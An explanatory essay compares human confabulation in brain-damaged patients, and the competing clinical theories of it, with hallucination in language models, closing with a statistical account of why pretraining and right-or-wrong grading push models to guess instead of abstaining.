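# Human confabulation as a model for AI hallucination

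## What confabulation is and how the word came to be used for AI

Confabulation is the production of a false statement or account without intent to deceive. Doctors use the word for a symptom, mostly of brain damage, in which a patient gives a wrong account of the past or present and believes it. Since 2023, many writers on artificial intelligence have borrowed the word for the false statements that language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce in fluent and confident prose. The more common name is "hallucination".

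*A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) compares the answers two patients gave when a doctor asked how their illness began. CD, a 33-year-old woman with meningitis, said she woke one morning with a strong headache, then began vomiting and could not keep her eyes open. Meningitis often begins this way. CA, a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff syndrome, said she had a bad sore throat and couldn't swallow, so she couldn't go to school, and her mother called the doctor. Korsakoff syndrome is a severe loss of memory that follows a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually after years of heavy drinking. The wording of the two answers does not show that CA's was false. She may well have missed school with a sore throat once, but that was not how the illness that had brought her to the doctor began.

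Most confabulations are plausible in this way, according to Dalla Barba and La Corte, and a listener needs outside knowledge to catch them. Another of their patients, MG, was waiting for a brain scan when he told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital only to accompany a friend, whose neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing.

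### Three groups of patients

CA belongs to the group that doctors have studied longest, patients with amnesia. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) defends a definition of Korsakoff syndrome in which memory and learning suffer "out of all proportion to other cognitive functions" in a patient who is otherwise alert and responsive. Kopelman's patient C, a man of 61 in a London hospital in the early 2000s, had an IQ of 90, not far below his estimated 101 before the illness. He gave the year as 1976 and his age as 42. After about ten weeks on the ward, he thought he had been there two days. He said that his brother had moved abroad and that they had long been out of touch, but the brother was visiting every week. Some of what C reported had once been true. He said he had worked as an aircraft technician the year before, but he had done that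 work about three decades earlier. Similar cases occur after an aneurysm (a weak, ballooning stretch of artery wall) ruptures on the anterior communicating artery, which lies beneath the frontal lobes.

Other patients make false statements about the current state of their own bodies. After damage to the right side of the brain, a person may lose the use of the left arm or leg and deny that anything is wrong, a condition neurologists call anosognosia. Dalla Barba and Kopelman (2016), in *Confabulations and related disorders*, summarise work by Paolo Bartolomeo and colleagues on such patients, some of whom also deny that the paralysed limb is theirs. These denials are not false memories, and specialists disagree about whether to call them confabulations. Kopelman argued in 2010 for limiting the word to false memories that arise unintentionally in neurological amnesia, because a wider use might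 lump together phenomena with different causes. The psychologist Max Coltheart uses the word more widely and sees confabulation as a general property of human thinking that comes from a drive to find causes. By Kopelman's definition, a language model could not literally confabulate, because it has no brain and so cannot have neurological amnesia.

Split-brain patients may confabulate even when their memory is sound and their limbs work. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons have cut the thick bundle of fibres connecting these patients' cerebral hemispheres. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech. An experimenter can show something to the right hemisphere alone, watch the patient respond to it, and ask why. Patients often reply at once with a sensible explanation of their behaviour, but it cannot be the real one because the speaking hemisphere never received the information that prompted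 the response. Bartolomeo and colleagues suspect a related process in denial of paralysis, where the confabulation may come at least partly from the left hemisphere's interpretation of faulty input from the damaged right hemisphere.

### What a language model does

A language model is a large neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It estimates the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it, written P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). During training, developers run the network over a very large body of text and adjust its numbers so that the token that really came next receives a higher probability. To produce an answer, software feeds in the user's question, picks one of the probable next tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Developers also train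 the model further on sample conversations and ratings of answers so that it responds to questions instead of just continuing the text.

Nothing in that loop requires the next token to be true. Suppose a user asks when an obscure chemist was born. Once the answer has got as far as "was born in", a year is by far the likeliest continuation. If the training text settled which year, that year will probably come out on top. If it did not, the probability spreads over many plausible years, and the software still picks one and sets it in the same grammatical sentence that a correct date would have filled. (Training can also make "I don't know" the likelier reply, so an invented date is not inevitable.)

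"Hallucination" is the usual name for a fluent statement by a model that is false or has no support. Invented references to books and articles are a familiar kind. In 2023 Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about these systems, had another favourite example, a chatbot's confident but made-up description of the contents of a web address.

### Truthfulness and honesty

The clinical cases show that truthfulness and honesty are different qualities, though people tend to treat them as one in ordinary talk. A statement is truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it matches what the speaker believes. Because people are right about most everyday matters, an honest answer is usually truthful too. A lie is normally neither, though a liar with a mistaken belief can say something true by accident.

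A person can say something false and sincerely believe it. *Stranger than Fiction*, a philosophical article on everyday confabulation, gives the clear example of Henry, whose memory is impaired after damage to his frontal lobes. Henry correctly reports that he is married and has four children. When asked how long he has been married, he says four months, but it has been thirty years. When asked how anyone could have four children after four months of marriage, he says they are adopted, which is also false. According to the article, Henry believes both answers, and the adoption is a hypothesis that fits the rest of what he takes to be true, even though it closely resembles something a liar would make up under questioning to explain away an inconsistency.

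Listeners sometimes mistake confabulation for lying. Psychiatric Times' *Confabulation* opens with Mr A, a 73-year-old former businessman who had a stroke after an aneurysm burst. In his nursing home he told stories about the staff, including that the aides were sleeping with him. No evidence supported the stories, and the aides called him "a liar and a troublemaker". They had established at most that his statements were untrue, but they concluded that he was being dishonest.

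Checking whether a statement is accurate takes different evidence from checking whether it is honest. A marriage certificate can settle whether Henry's figure is correct, but clinicians judge whether he believes it from his manner, the absence of any motive to deceive and, in some patients, the fact that they act on what they have said. Anyone can check a language model's reference against a library catalogue, but the model's honesty is harder to judge. Honesty requires something that functions as belief, and whether models have anything of the kind is an open question. If they do not, their false statements are neither honest nor dishonest. If they do, some of their false statements might match that inner state and others might not, and using a single word for all of them would hide the difference.

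### From Korsakoff to "honest lying"

Sergei Korsakoff, a Moscow psychiatrist, described the amnesia that now bears his name in reports that *Cerebral localization of higher functions* dates to 1887–1891. According to Pearce (2022), in *Wernicke-Korsakoff encephalopathy*, Korsakoff drew on at least thirty patients who drank heavily and fourteen who did not. He noted that the amnesia may become apparent only after a long conversation. If a visitor leaves the room for a few moments and returns, the patient has no idea that anyone was there before, but memories from before the illness often remain intact.

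Korsakoff's own term for the false recollections was "pseudo-reminiscences". Lorente-Rovira, Berrios and colleagues (2011) report in *Confabulations (I)* that the patients believed they were correct, so sincerity was part of the description from the start. Korsakoff attributed the errors to a confusion of "old recollections with present impressions", an explanation that fits CA's sore throat rather well.

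The word "confabulation" came a little later, from psychiatrists writing in German. Dalla Barba and Kopelman doubt that anyone will ever establish who introduced it, but their candidates are Carl Wernicke, in a textbook of 1900, and Karl Bonhoeffer, in a paper of 1904. In 1912 the French psychiatrist Chaslin still treated the word as foreign, writing of "the Germans' Confabulations". According to Psychiatric Times, Bonhoeffer made his main contribution in 1901, when he distinguished a "confabulation of embarrassment", with which a patient covers a gap in memory that someone has just exposed, from a spontaneous kind that goes well beyond any such need. The idea of embarrassment fits poorly with Korsakoff's sincere patients, because a person who covers up a gap has some inkling that it is there and is closer to bluffing than to honest error.

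Twentieth-century definitions mostly moved away from treating confabulation as bluffing. In 1961, Talland excluded intentional falsification and random guesses. Berlyne's often-quoted 1972 definition was "a falsification of memory occurring in clear consciousness" in a patient whose memory disorder has an organic cause. "Clear consciousness" rules out delirium, in which people also talk nonsense about where they are. Berlyne's definition did not mention intent, but Morris Moscovitch made it central in 1989 with the phrase "honest lying". He meant that the patient typically does not intend to deceive and is unaware that the statements are false. The phrase is literally a contradiction, since lying requires intent, but it describes how confabulation sounds to a listener. Not everyone agreed at the time that confabulation was unintentional. Psychiatric Times cites a 1986 paper for a description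 of it as an extreme form of lying.

Confabulation research used to be a very small field. In the medical database PubMed, Dalla Barba and Kopelman found only one neuropsychological paper on confabulation from 1987, compared with 31 from 2016.

### The move into AI

Computer scientists used both "confabulation" and "hallucination" before chatbots existed, and not always for mistakes. In image processing around 2000, "hallucination" meant a useful technique in which a program adds plausible detail to a blurred picture of a face. In 2017, Google researchers applied the word to machine translations unrelated to the source text. In 2021, Meta warned that its chatbot BlenderBot 2 was prone to "hallucinate", meaning to make confident statements that are not true. Newspapers took up the word after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

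"Confabulation" had earlier technical uses. In the 1990s, Stephen Thaler used it for false or degraded memories in artificial neural networks, which he regarded as a source of new ideas. In 2005, Robert Hecht-Nielsen used it for selecting the concept one would most expect to follow a given context. This closely resembles what a language model does with tokens, and he was describing the process working as it should.

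The present use goes back to the technology journalist Benj Edwards, who proposed the word in March 2023 as a more accurate alternative to "hallucination" and made the case for it to a wide readership in an Ars Technica article that April. In medicine, a hallucination is a perception of something that is not there, and a chatbot that gets a date wrong has not perceived anything. Edwards thought "confabulation" better described a "creative gap-filling principle" at work in the models, since in people the brain fills gaps in memory with no intention to deceive anyone. This is an old idea and one of several clinical theories. It is much closer to Bonhoeffer's description of a patient covering a gap, though Edwards leaves out the embarrassment, than to Korsakoff's description of a patient mixing up old memories and new impressions.

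In an April 2023 post, *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, Willison used "hallucinate or confabulate" as if the two words were interchangeable. He recommended Edwards's article but argued that the public needed a blunt warning instead of a debate about terms. "Lie" has obvious merits as a warning, but it repeats the inference Mr A's aides made, that a speaker who says something false is dishonest. In medicine, Andrew Smith, Felix Greaves and Trishan Panch discussed the choice between "hallucination" and "confabulation" in a journal article in November 2023.

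In July 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal body that develops measurements and technical standards, officially adopted the word in a guide to the risks of generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists "confabulation" second among twelve risks and defines it as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users. It mentions "hallucinations" and "fabrications" only as colloquial names for the same thing. The guide also counts as confabulation any output that departs from the user's prompt or contradicts what the model produced earlier in the same context. Some AI researchers have since given the word narrower technical meanings.

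The NIST definition leaves out most of the clinical content found in Berlyne's and Moscovitch's. It doesn't mention belief, memory or the absence of intent, and it mentions deception only as something that may happen to the reader. Instead, it refers to confidence, which is a property of the prose. NIST also gives a different cause. Doctors mostly look for an injury when a patient confabulates, whereas NIST calls the behaviour "a natural result of the way generative models are designed", since such models approximate the statistics of their training data and can produce true and false sentences by the same process. In a footnote, NIST reports that some commenters objected to "hallucination" and "fabrication" because the words attribute human characteristics to machines. The footnote doesn't include "confabulation" in this objection, which is odd because that word comes from descriptions of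 human patients.

So the word came to AI from clinical use but kept little of its clinical meaning, and whether the comparison is more than a figure of speech depends on two questions. The first is whether the clinical literature supports a general category of unfounded but non-deceptive assertion that includes CA's sore throat, the denied paralysis and the split-brain patient's invented reason. Kopelman's narrow definition is a reason to doubt that it does. Falsehood alone cannot define such a category because, as *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* points out, the process that yields a false memory can also yield a true one by luck. A better candidate for the common element is that the statements are ill-grounded, meaning that they come from a process that does not reliably track whether they are true. The second question is whether language models fall under this category, if it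 exists. That depends on how a model arrives at an answer when its training has not supplied one, and on whether "non-deceptive" means anything for a system that may have no beliefs to be sincere about.

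## How amnesic patients come to state false memories

Researchers who study amnesia agree that stories like the one about CA's sore throat are ill-grounded. But they have at least four theories of what goes wrong, and they disagree about whether a single theory could explain confabulation in every patient.

### Kinds of false memory

In 1987, Kopelman divided confabulations into two kinds. A provoked confabulation is a false memory that a patient states in response to a question or a memory test, and a spontaneous confabulation is one that the patient offers unasked. The distinction became influential, but it is hard to apply on a ward because someone is nearly always talking to the patient. In *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996) pointed out that an examiner can never be sure that a story was unprompted, so they classified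 patients by their behaviour instead. A man who said he was going to give a speech to parliament would count as a spontaneous confabulator only if he acted on it, for example by packing a suitcase.

Armin Schnider, a Swiss neurologist, later expanded the scheme to four forms. The simplest is the intrusion, a wrong word that a patient adds when recalling a learned list. Healthy people produce about one in an entire standard test. A 42-year-old woman in the 1996 study, who had been hit by a car, produced 37. Most of them came from other tests, some of which she had taken days before. She never confabulated in conversation, and she knew where she was.

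Momentary confabulations are false memories that come up in conversation, usually in answer to a question. Clinicians report this form more often than any other. One example from the same study is a 53-year-old woman with a burst aneurysm and a history of heavy drinking. When the staff asked where she was, she made up a story to explain why the hospital had to be in a different city. She also described unrealistic plans for the day but never acted on them. The researchers could not tell from her behaviour whether she believed any of it.

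In behaviourally spontaneous confabulation, the patient acts on the false memory and is also disoriented, for example about the date, the place or the reason for being there. Schnider's clearest case was a 58-year-old woman who had had a ruptured aneurysm of the anterior communicating artery. One morning she got up, packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse. She said she had to look after her little boy, who had not eaten yet, although all her children were adults. On other days she walked into another patient's room and said it was her living room.

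Fantastic confabulations are stories that could hardly be true of anyone. *Forms of confabulation* (Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues, 2012) describes a man of 34 whose brain had lacked oxygen during a cardiac arrest. For weeks he said he was a spy on an important mission at the hospital, and that a helicopter full of armed soldiers had landed in his garden the day before and tried to kill him. He told these stories mostly from his bed. He sometimes tried to leave the unit, but he never said why.

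### One disorder or several

Spontaneous and provoked confabulation can each occur without the other, so neither is simply a more severe form of the other. Several researchers had assumed that spontaneous confabulation was the more severe form, in which case patients who act on their false memories should also produce the most intrusions. Schnider's group checked this in 16 patients with similarly poor recall, six of whom had acted on their confabulations, and found no difference in intrusions between the six and the rest. The woman who packed her suitcase produced none, and another of the six produced three, which is within the normal range. Three patients who never acted on a false memory produced 19, 20 and 37. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation.

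Patients who made more intrusions also recalled somewhat more of the right words after a delay and did better at a test of producing words quickly. Schnider and colleagues suggested that these patients search widely in a damaged memory and bring up wrong words along with the right ones. The larger 2012 study did not find the same link between intrusions and better performance, so this explanation is still a guess.

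The 2012 study covered 29 amnesic patients, ten of whom acted on their confabulations. It added a questionnaire about the patient's life, surroundings and general knowledge. Healthy people give no confabulated answers to it. The number of false answers was not reliably related to the number of intrusions. The man with the spy stories had 21 false answers, more than anyone else, but only one intrusion.

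Momentary confabulation is less clearly distinct from the kind that patients act on. Patients who acted on their confabulations gave ten false answers on average, against five for the others, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers left out the questions about time and place. One patient who acted had given only one false answer, while a patient who gave seven acted on none of them. Nahum and colleagues conclude that behaviourally spontaneous confabulation is a special case of the momentary form with its own cause.

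Both studies come from Schnider's own group, and some of the dissociations are based on only one or two patients. The best supported is the one between intrusions and the other categories, because it appeared in both samples. Dalla Barba and La Corte think the scheme sorts patients by the wrong feature. In their data, false memories have much the same content whether or not a question provoked them, so they would classify by content. Still, the dissociations are a good reason to check which patients each theory was based on, and some of the disputes below look smaller after doing so.

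### Reality filtering

Schnider built his theory on the patients who act on their false memories. He asked why a woman with grown-up children would feel that a baby needed feeding now. Healthy people may also remember feeding a baby, but they don't act as if the baby still needed feeding. Something must mark such memories as not belonging to the present, a process Schnider calls reality filtering.

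His group measures it with a picture task in two runs. In the first, the patient sees 120 line drawings for two seconds each and says whether each one has already appeared. Eight drawings come back five times, so "yes" is the right answer 40 times and "no" 80 times. The patient can do this run by familiarity alone. About an hour later, the examiner shows the same set of drawings in a different order and asks the patient to forget the first run and report only repeats within the second. Every drawing is now familiar, so the patient has to sense whether the familiarity comes from a minute ago or an hour ago.

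The score, called temporal context confusion or TCC, compares the errors in the two runs:

TCC = FP₂/hits₂ − FP₁/hits₁

Hits are the repeats that the patient correctly reports. False positives (FP) are drawings that the patient reports as repeats on their first appearance in that run. The small numbers refer to the runs. An invented patient might have 36 hits and 4 false positives in the first run, and 34 hits and 24 false positives in the second. The first ratio is 4/36, or 0.11, and the second is 24/34, or 0.71, which gives a TCC of about 0.59. In the group's earlier studies, healthy people and amnesic patients who did not confabulate scored below 0.3.

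Dividing by the hits and then subtracting the first run's result keeps the score from merely measuring poor memory or a habit of saying yes. A second invented patient might have only 20 hits, with 10 false positives, in the first run, then 18 hits and 10 false positives in the second. This patient's memory is much worse than the first patient's, but the TCC is only about 0.06 because the second run added almost no confusion.

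In 1996, every tested patient who acted on confabulations scored higher than every other amnesic patient and every healthy volunteer. In 2012, patients who acted on confabulations averaged 0.52 and the other amnesic patients 0.18, but the two groups overlapped. The man with the spy stories, whom the researchers left out of both averages, scored 0.57 although he did not clearly act on what he said. The score (TCC) correlates most closely with disorientation, as patients with a higher TCC correctly answered fewer questions about time, place and circumstances.

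*Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) reports that brain damage in 14 patients overlapped most in the rear inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex, the region of the frontal lobes just above the eye sockets. Healthy people use the same area during the second run of the picture task. But the lesion cannot be the whole cause, because most people with this kind of damage never develop lasting confusion about reality, and nearly all of those who develop it eventually recover.

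Scalp recordings of electrical activity suggest when the filter acts. In healthy people, almost every drawing evokes a negative voltage over the front of the head 200 to 300 milliseconds after it appears. The exceptions are drawings when first shown within the second run, which are the ones that confused patients mistake for repeats. Signs of learning and recognition come later, at 400 to 600 milliseconds. Schnider infers that the brain sorts a memory as current or not before the person recognises what the memory is about.

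According to this theory, when a cue brings up a memory or thought that does not belong to the present, the orbitofrontal cortex signals this within about 300 milliseconds. It may use the same mechanism by which animals learn that an expected reward has stopped coming. The person then recognises the thought and stores it again, labelled as real or imagined. Patients without the signal experience every thought as if it concerned the present, so an old duty feels like today's duty. The error can also reinforce itself, because the patient stores the false idea as something experienced. Schnider reports that some patients recall events they had only talked about as if they had lived through them.

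The filter marks whether a thought belongs to the present, and does so before the thought's content is clear. Dalla Barba and La Corte object that 300 milliseconds is far too short to check a memory such as having had dinner at a restaurant last night, but the filter is not supposed to check whether the dinner took place. Their second objection is stronger. The task covers minutes, or an hour at most, whereas patients confuse the present with things that happened decades ago. Schnider can answer this only indirectly, by pointing out that patients' scores return to normal as they stop confabulating and recover their bearings, which would be unlikely if the task were unrelated to their condition.

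The task also has practical limits, most of which Schnider lists. A patient who stores nothing from the first run cannot confuse it with the second. One patient was so suspicious of the second run that he denied that any item was repeated, and he made the usual errors only after the examiner told him that correct recognitions would count too. The task may predict poorly when researchers pick patients by disease without matching them for severity of amnesia.

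If Schnider is right, patients who act on their false memories are entirely sincere. Nahum and colleagues call their confabulations an "honest account of their falsely perceived reality". In Schnider's account, these patients aren't ignoring doubts, because the signal that would have raised them never came. But he claims this only for patients who confuse reality, who by his estimate are a fairly small share of those who give false answers in conversation.

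### Strategic retrieval

A rival theory about how people search their memories comes from Morris Moscovitch, who coined the phrase "honest lying", and from his later work with Asaf Gilboa and others, published in 2006. Often a cue brings up the right memory at once. When it does not, a person has to search deliberately and check what turns up against what else they know. Moscovitch calls this effortful process strategic retrieval and thinks frontal damage disrupts it. The patient is then left with only automatic retrieval, and mistakes the first idea that comes to mind for a memory.

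In CA's case, for example, the doctor's question about how her illness began is a cue that might well bring up a childhood illness. A healthy woman of 67 could have the same thought for a moment, but she would notice that she has not been to school for half a century and would search her memory again. If CA's monitoring has failed, nothing stops her from giving the sore throat as her answer. The theory needs both the faulty memory and the missing check, because even without the check, a patient whose cues always brought up the right memory would never say anything false.

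The most telling evidence comes from well-known stories. Moscovitch's group found that confabulating patients put wrong details into accounts of historical events, and Gilboa's group found the same with fairy tales and Bible stories. A failed check can explain these errors, but a failed filter for the present cannot, because a patient who gets a fairy tale wrong has not confused the past with the present. Nahum and colleagues reply that some patients who are severely confused about reality make no errors of general knowledge. Both observations can be true if the two failures are separate and some patients have both. Gilboa's group described patients who failed both the picture task and a test of telling very similar items apart, and Schnider accepts that both processes may contribute in some patients.

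The 2012 study gives the monitoring theory some indirect support. Slowness on a test of switching between tasks was the best predictor of false answers on the questionnaire, accounting for 70 per cent of the variation between patients. Psychologists class switching as part of executive function, and older theories had blamed confabulation on a mixture of amnesia and poor executive function. But only 19 patients answered the questionnaire. One of them, the man with the spy stories, was both very slow and the most prolific confabulator, and one extreme case can greatly strengthen a correlation in so small a group. Among patients who acted on their confabulations, executive function added nothing to what other measures already predicted.

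The psychologist Marcia Johnson made a related suggestion, that confabulating patients cannot tell where a memory came from and so mistake imagined events for real ones. This proposal has less support. When her group tested it, a confabulating patient was no worse at identifying the source of memories than patients with frontal damage who did not confabulate. The difficulty may be common in patients with frontal damage, but it cannot be what distinguishes those who confabulate.

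Dalla Barba and La Corte reject monitoring theories in principle, arguing that these theories put a homunculus in the frontal lobe, a little person who inspects memories and passes only the true ones on to consciousness. This criticism is too harsh, because a process can compare two things without understanding either. But they are right that a theory of checking should specify what the check compares a memory with and how it could detect that a plausible memory is false. The review *Confabulations (II)* nevertheless concludes that the latest version of strategic retrieval is the model best able to incorporate the useful parts of the others.

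CA is also sincere on this theory, but in a weaker sense than the woman with the suitcase is on Schnider's theory. CA believes in the sore throat because nothing has ruled it out, and she may still have the knowledge that would have ruled it out.

### Habits mistaken for events

Gianfranco Dalla Barba's theory begins with a distinction between two ways of being aware of time. One is knowing impersonal facts about the past and future, such as who used to be president. The other, which he calls temporal consciousness, is remembering or anticipating one's own experiences, such as last night's dinner or tomorrow's. Amnesic patients often keep the first but lose or distort the second. For example, a patient may correctly say what happened to Princess Diana and then give a false account of yesterday.

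According to the theory, single events leave fragile memory traces, while things someone has done hundreds of times leave sturdy ones. Brain damage may destroy the fragile traces or make them inaccessible. Temporal consciousness still works in a confabulating patient, but only the sturdy traces are available to it, so the patient remembers a habit as something that happened on a particular day. Hospital patients asked what they did yesterday often say that they went to work or had dinner at home as usual. They make the same mistake about the future. One of Dalla Barba's patients, MB, said he had to go out and buy clothes, and tried to leave his room because he thought a taxi was waiting downstairs.

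The group tested this with a recognition task in which patients saw some items once and others four times. Confabulating patients tended to judge that the repeated items had appeared only once, while amnesic patients who did not confabulate did not make this error. The result answers Schnider's fair criticism in 2013 that nobody had proposed an experiment to verify the temporal theories. It shows the predicted confusion with laboratory items, but does not establish whether patients also mistake their memories of many ordinary dinners for a memory of last night's dinner.

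The content of confabulations fits the theory fairly well. In the group's studies, bizarre or implausible stories made up less than 5 per cent of the total, and habits and repeated events were by far the largest class. CA's answer could belong to this class if she often stayed home from school as a child. But there is no sign that MG regularly took friends to neurologists, so his story about the friend does not fit. To cover such cases, Dalla Barba and La Corte add a second process. They suggest that when no habit fits, the brain settles on the best available explanation of the patient's situation. That is reasonable for MG, who had to explain why he was in a waiting room. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because a plausible confabulation that is not a habit can now count as an explanation.

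Schnider regards the temporal theories as entirely compatible with reality filtering, as long as they are meant to apply to only some patients. But the two accounts differ over the hippocampus, a structure deep in each temporal lobe that the brain needs to form new memories of events.

### Whether a working hippocampus is required

Dalla Barba and La Corte hold that the hippocampus places memories in a person's own time. If so, patients need some of it left to confabulate. A partly working hippocampus, or an intact one that receives distorted information, will produce false memories. A patient who has lost the hippocampus on both sides of the brain should remember nothing and make nothing up. In support, they cite a review of 79 confabulating patients, none of whom had hippocampal lesions, and 28 further patients whose hippocampi were also normal.

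Schnider denies that hippocampal damage protects anyone from confabulating. His patients often have no such damage, but he says it can also be maximal. One of his examples is a young lawyer with limbic encephalitis, an inflammation that attacks the memory regions of the brain, who searched desperately for her files because she was sure the court was expecting her. Dalla Barba and La Corte replied that her inflammation was severe in the left hippocampus but only mild in the right. A 1973 report describes another confabulating patient, who had destruction throughout the limbic lobe, which includes the hippocampus. In their view, the report does not document complete damage on both sides.

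Both sides agree that losing the hippocampus does not make a patient confabulate. Schnider and colleagues wrote in their 1996 paper that the amnesia caused by hippocampal lesions does not come with spontaneous confabulation. The two sides disagree about whether losing all of the hippocampus prevents confabulation in a patient who also has other damage, such as orbitofrontal damage. Schnider mostly cites cases of extensive damage, which do not settle this, and complete damage in both hemispheres is rare. Dalla Barba and La Corte say that one confirmed group of patients who confabulate despite such complete damage would disprove their model.

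Even if no such patients are ever found, their absence would not favour their theory much. The strategic retrieval account also requires some memory to come up before a check can fail to reject it. And most patients with brain damage meet the requirement of partial preservation on at least one side, whether or not they confabulate.

### Wishes and gaps

None of these theories explains why a patient states one false memory and not another. Martin Conway and others have argued that patients' motives partly determine this. In 1996, Conway proposed that confabulation helps a person with a damaged memory keep a coherent sense of self. Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues later reported that confabulations tend to be pleasant, as if the patients were improving on their circumstances. For example, a patient in hospital with brain damage may claim to be at work or visiting a sick friend, and either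 would be a better situation.

Many confabulations are unpleasant. One man in the 2012 study believed that his wife and daughter had recently died and that he had to arrange their funeral, although both were visiting him regularly. A motive could still have produced this belief, since people do not wish only for pleasant things, but a theory flexible enough to explain even this belief as a wish does not predict very much.

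Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016), in *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, tested whether pleasant pictures affect the filter itself. They recorded the electrical brain activity of 19 healthy people during a version of the picture task that used photographs, half of them neutral and half positive. The participants were slightly slower and less accurate with the positive photographs, so the emotion did register, but the filter's electrical signature in the second run was the same for both kinds. Liverani and colleagues take this as evidence against a motivational explanation of confabulations that patients act on. The evidence is fairly weak because nobody in the study had brain damage, the positive photographs were calming ones, and seeing a stranger's landscape is very different from a patient's wish to be at home. The result is also compatible with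 the milder claim, which Schnider himself allows, that motives may shape what patients' false ideas are about even if a failed filter is the reason they believe them.

Gap-filling is the oldest of these explanations, going back to Bonhoeffer's patients who covered an embarrassing gap in their memory. The evidence for it is mixed, though Dalla Barba and La Corte consider it disproved and *Confabulations (II)* calls the early versions outdated. Schnider's group found in 1996 that some confabulating patients, including some who acted on their stories, recognised repeated pictures about as well as healthy people. Their recall was very poor, but they had stored the information, so at least part of their trouble was not a gap in memory. Confabulating patients also showed no general tendency to answer questions about things that do not exist. In 2012, though, the patients who answered more of those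 questions did give more momentary confabulations. Edwards recommended the term "confabulation" for chatbots because of a "gap-filling principle", which has some support as an explanation of false answers in conversation but very little as an explanation of patients who act on their confabulations.

Bonhoeffer's version of the gap-filling explanation also casts the most doubt on the patient's sincerity. But gaps can fill without the patient trying to hide them. In 1921 the psychiatrist Arnold Pick compared the process to vision, where the brain fills in each eye's blind spot without the viewer noticing. A patient whose memory worked this way would be entirely sincere. Nahum and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether patients fill gaps in the way Pick described, out of embarrassment, or to make their illness more bearable. The 53-year-old woman who said her hospital was in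 another city could fit any of these explanations. She played down her memory problems whenever they came up, which might mean that she was hiding them or that she did not know she had them.

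## How a language model comes to answer what it does not know

Clinicians have to infer from behaviour and brain scans why a patient gave a false answer. Researchers with full access to a language model can record every number the network computes while producing a false answer, change some of those numbers and run the same question again. They can therefore trace the causes of a model's false answer much further back than the causes of CA's answer about a sore throat.

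In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author and a computer scientist at OpenAI. They requested only the day and month, and only if the model knew them. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

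### A rare fact in a common form

All three answers were real dates in the requested format because of pretraining, the initial training on a very large body of text. Dates are common in that text, so the network learns what a date looks like and where in a sentence it goes. But one computer scientist's birthday may appear once or not at all, and no rule would let the network infer it from other people's birthdays.

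Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem by comparing two tasks. One is producing true statements. The other is sorting: someone mixes valid statements from the training text with an equal number of plausible errors, and the task is to tell them apart. Any language model can do the sorting if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The theorem links the mistakes in the two tasks:

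error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of plausible errors. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in real text. Pretraining pushes this gap towards zero because it trains the model to match the frequencies in real text. A model that cannot distinguish right birthdays from wrong ones will therefore produce wrong ones.

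For facts that follow no pattern, the rate of false statements is at least roughly the share of them that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays occur once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong because it occurs so often. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species seen only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about one in five. In the same way, the number of birthdays that occur once indicates how many never occur.

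Removing every error from the training text would not solve the problem, nor would adding many examples of people admitting ignorance. A model that always produced "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would imitate the text poorly, and pretraining rewards imitation.

The theorem applies only to models straight after pretraining. It also does not explain invented references, a notorious kind of hallucination, because most publications come up many times in the training text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The theory also has little to do with truth in the ordinary sense. *Innovation* (2026), another theoretical paper, points out that in the 2024 framework behind this work, a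 fact is anything the source documents might contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The newer theorem does separate errors from valid statements, but it assumes that the training text contains no errors.

### Why guessing pays

Developers can use post-training, the further training on conversations and ratings, to teach a model to abstain, which means saying "I don't know" or declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages abstention. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than an abstention. This is true even of a blind guess at a birthday, which has about one chance in 365 of being right. Of ten popular tests in their survey, nine gave no credit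 for abstaining and the tenth gave only partial credit.

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence level that the examiner picks and announces. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

and this is above zero only if p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 here, which is a slip. The 2026 version has 3.) With a confidence of 0.4, answering earns 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points on average, so it is much better to abstain. Under ordinary grading, the same answer would earn 0.4 points on average.

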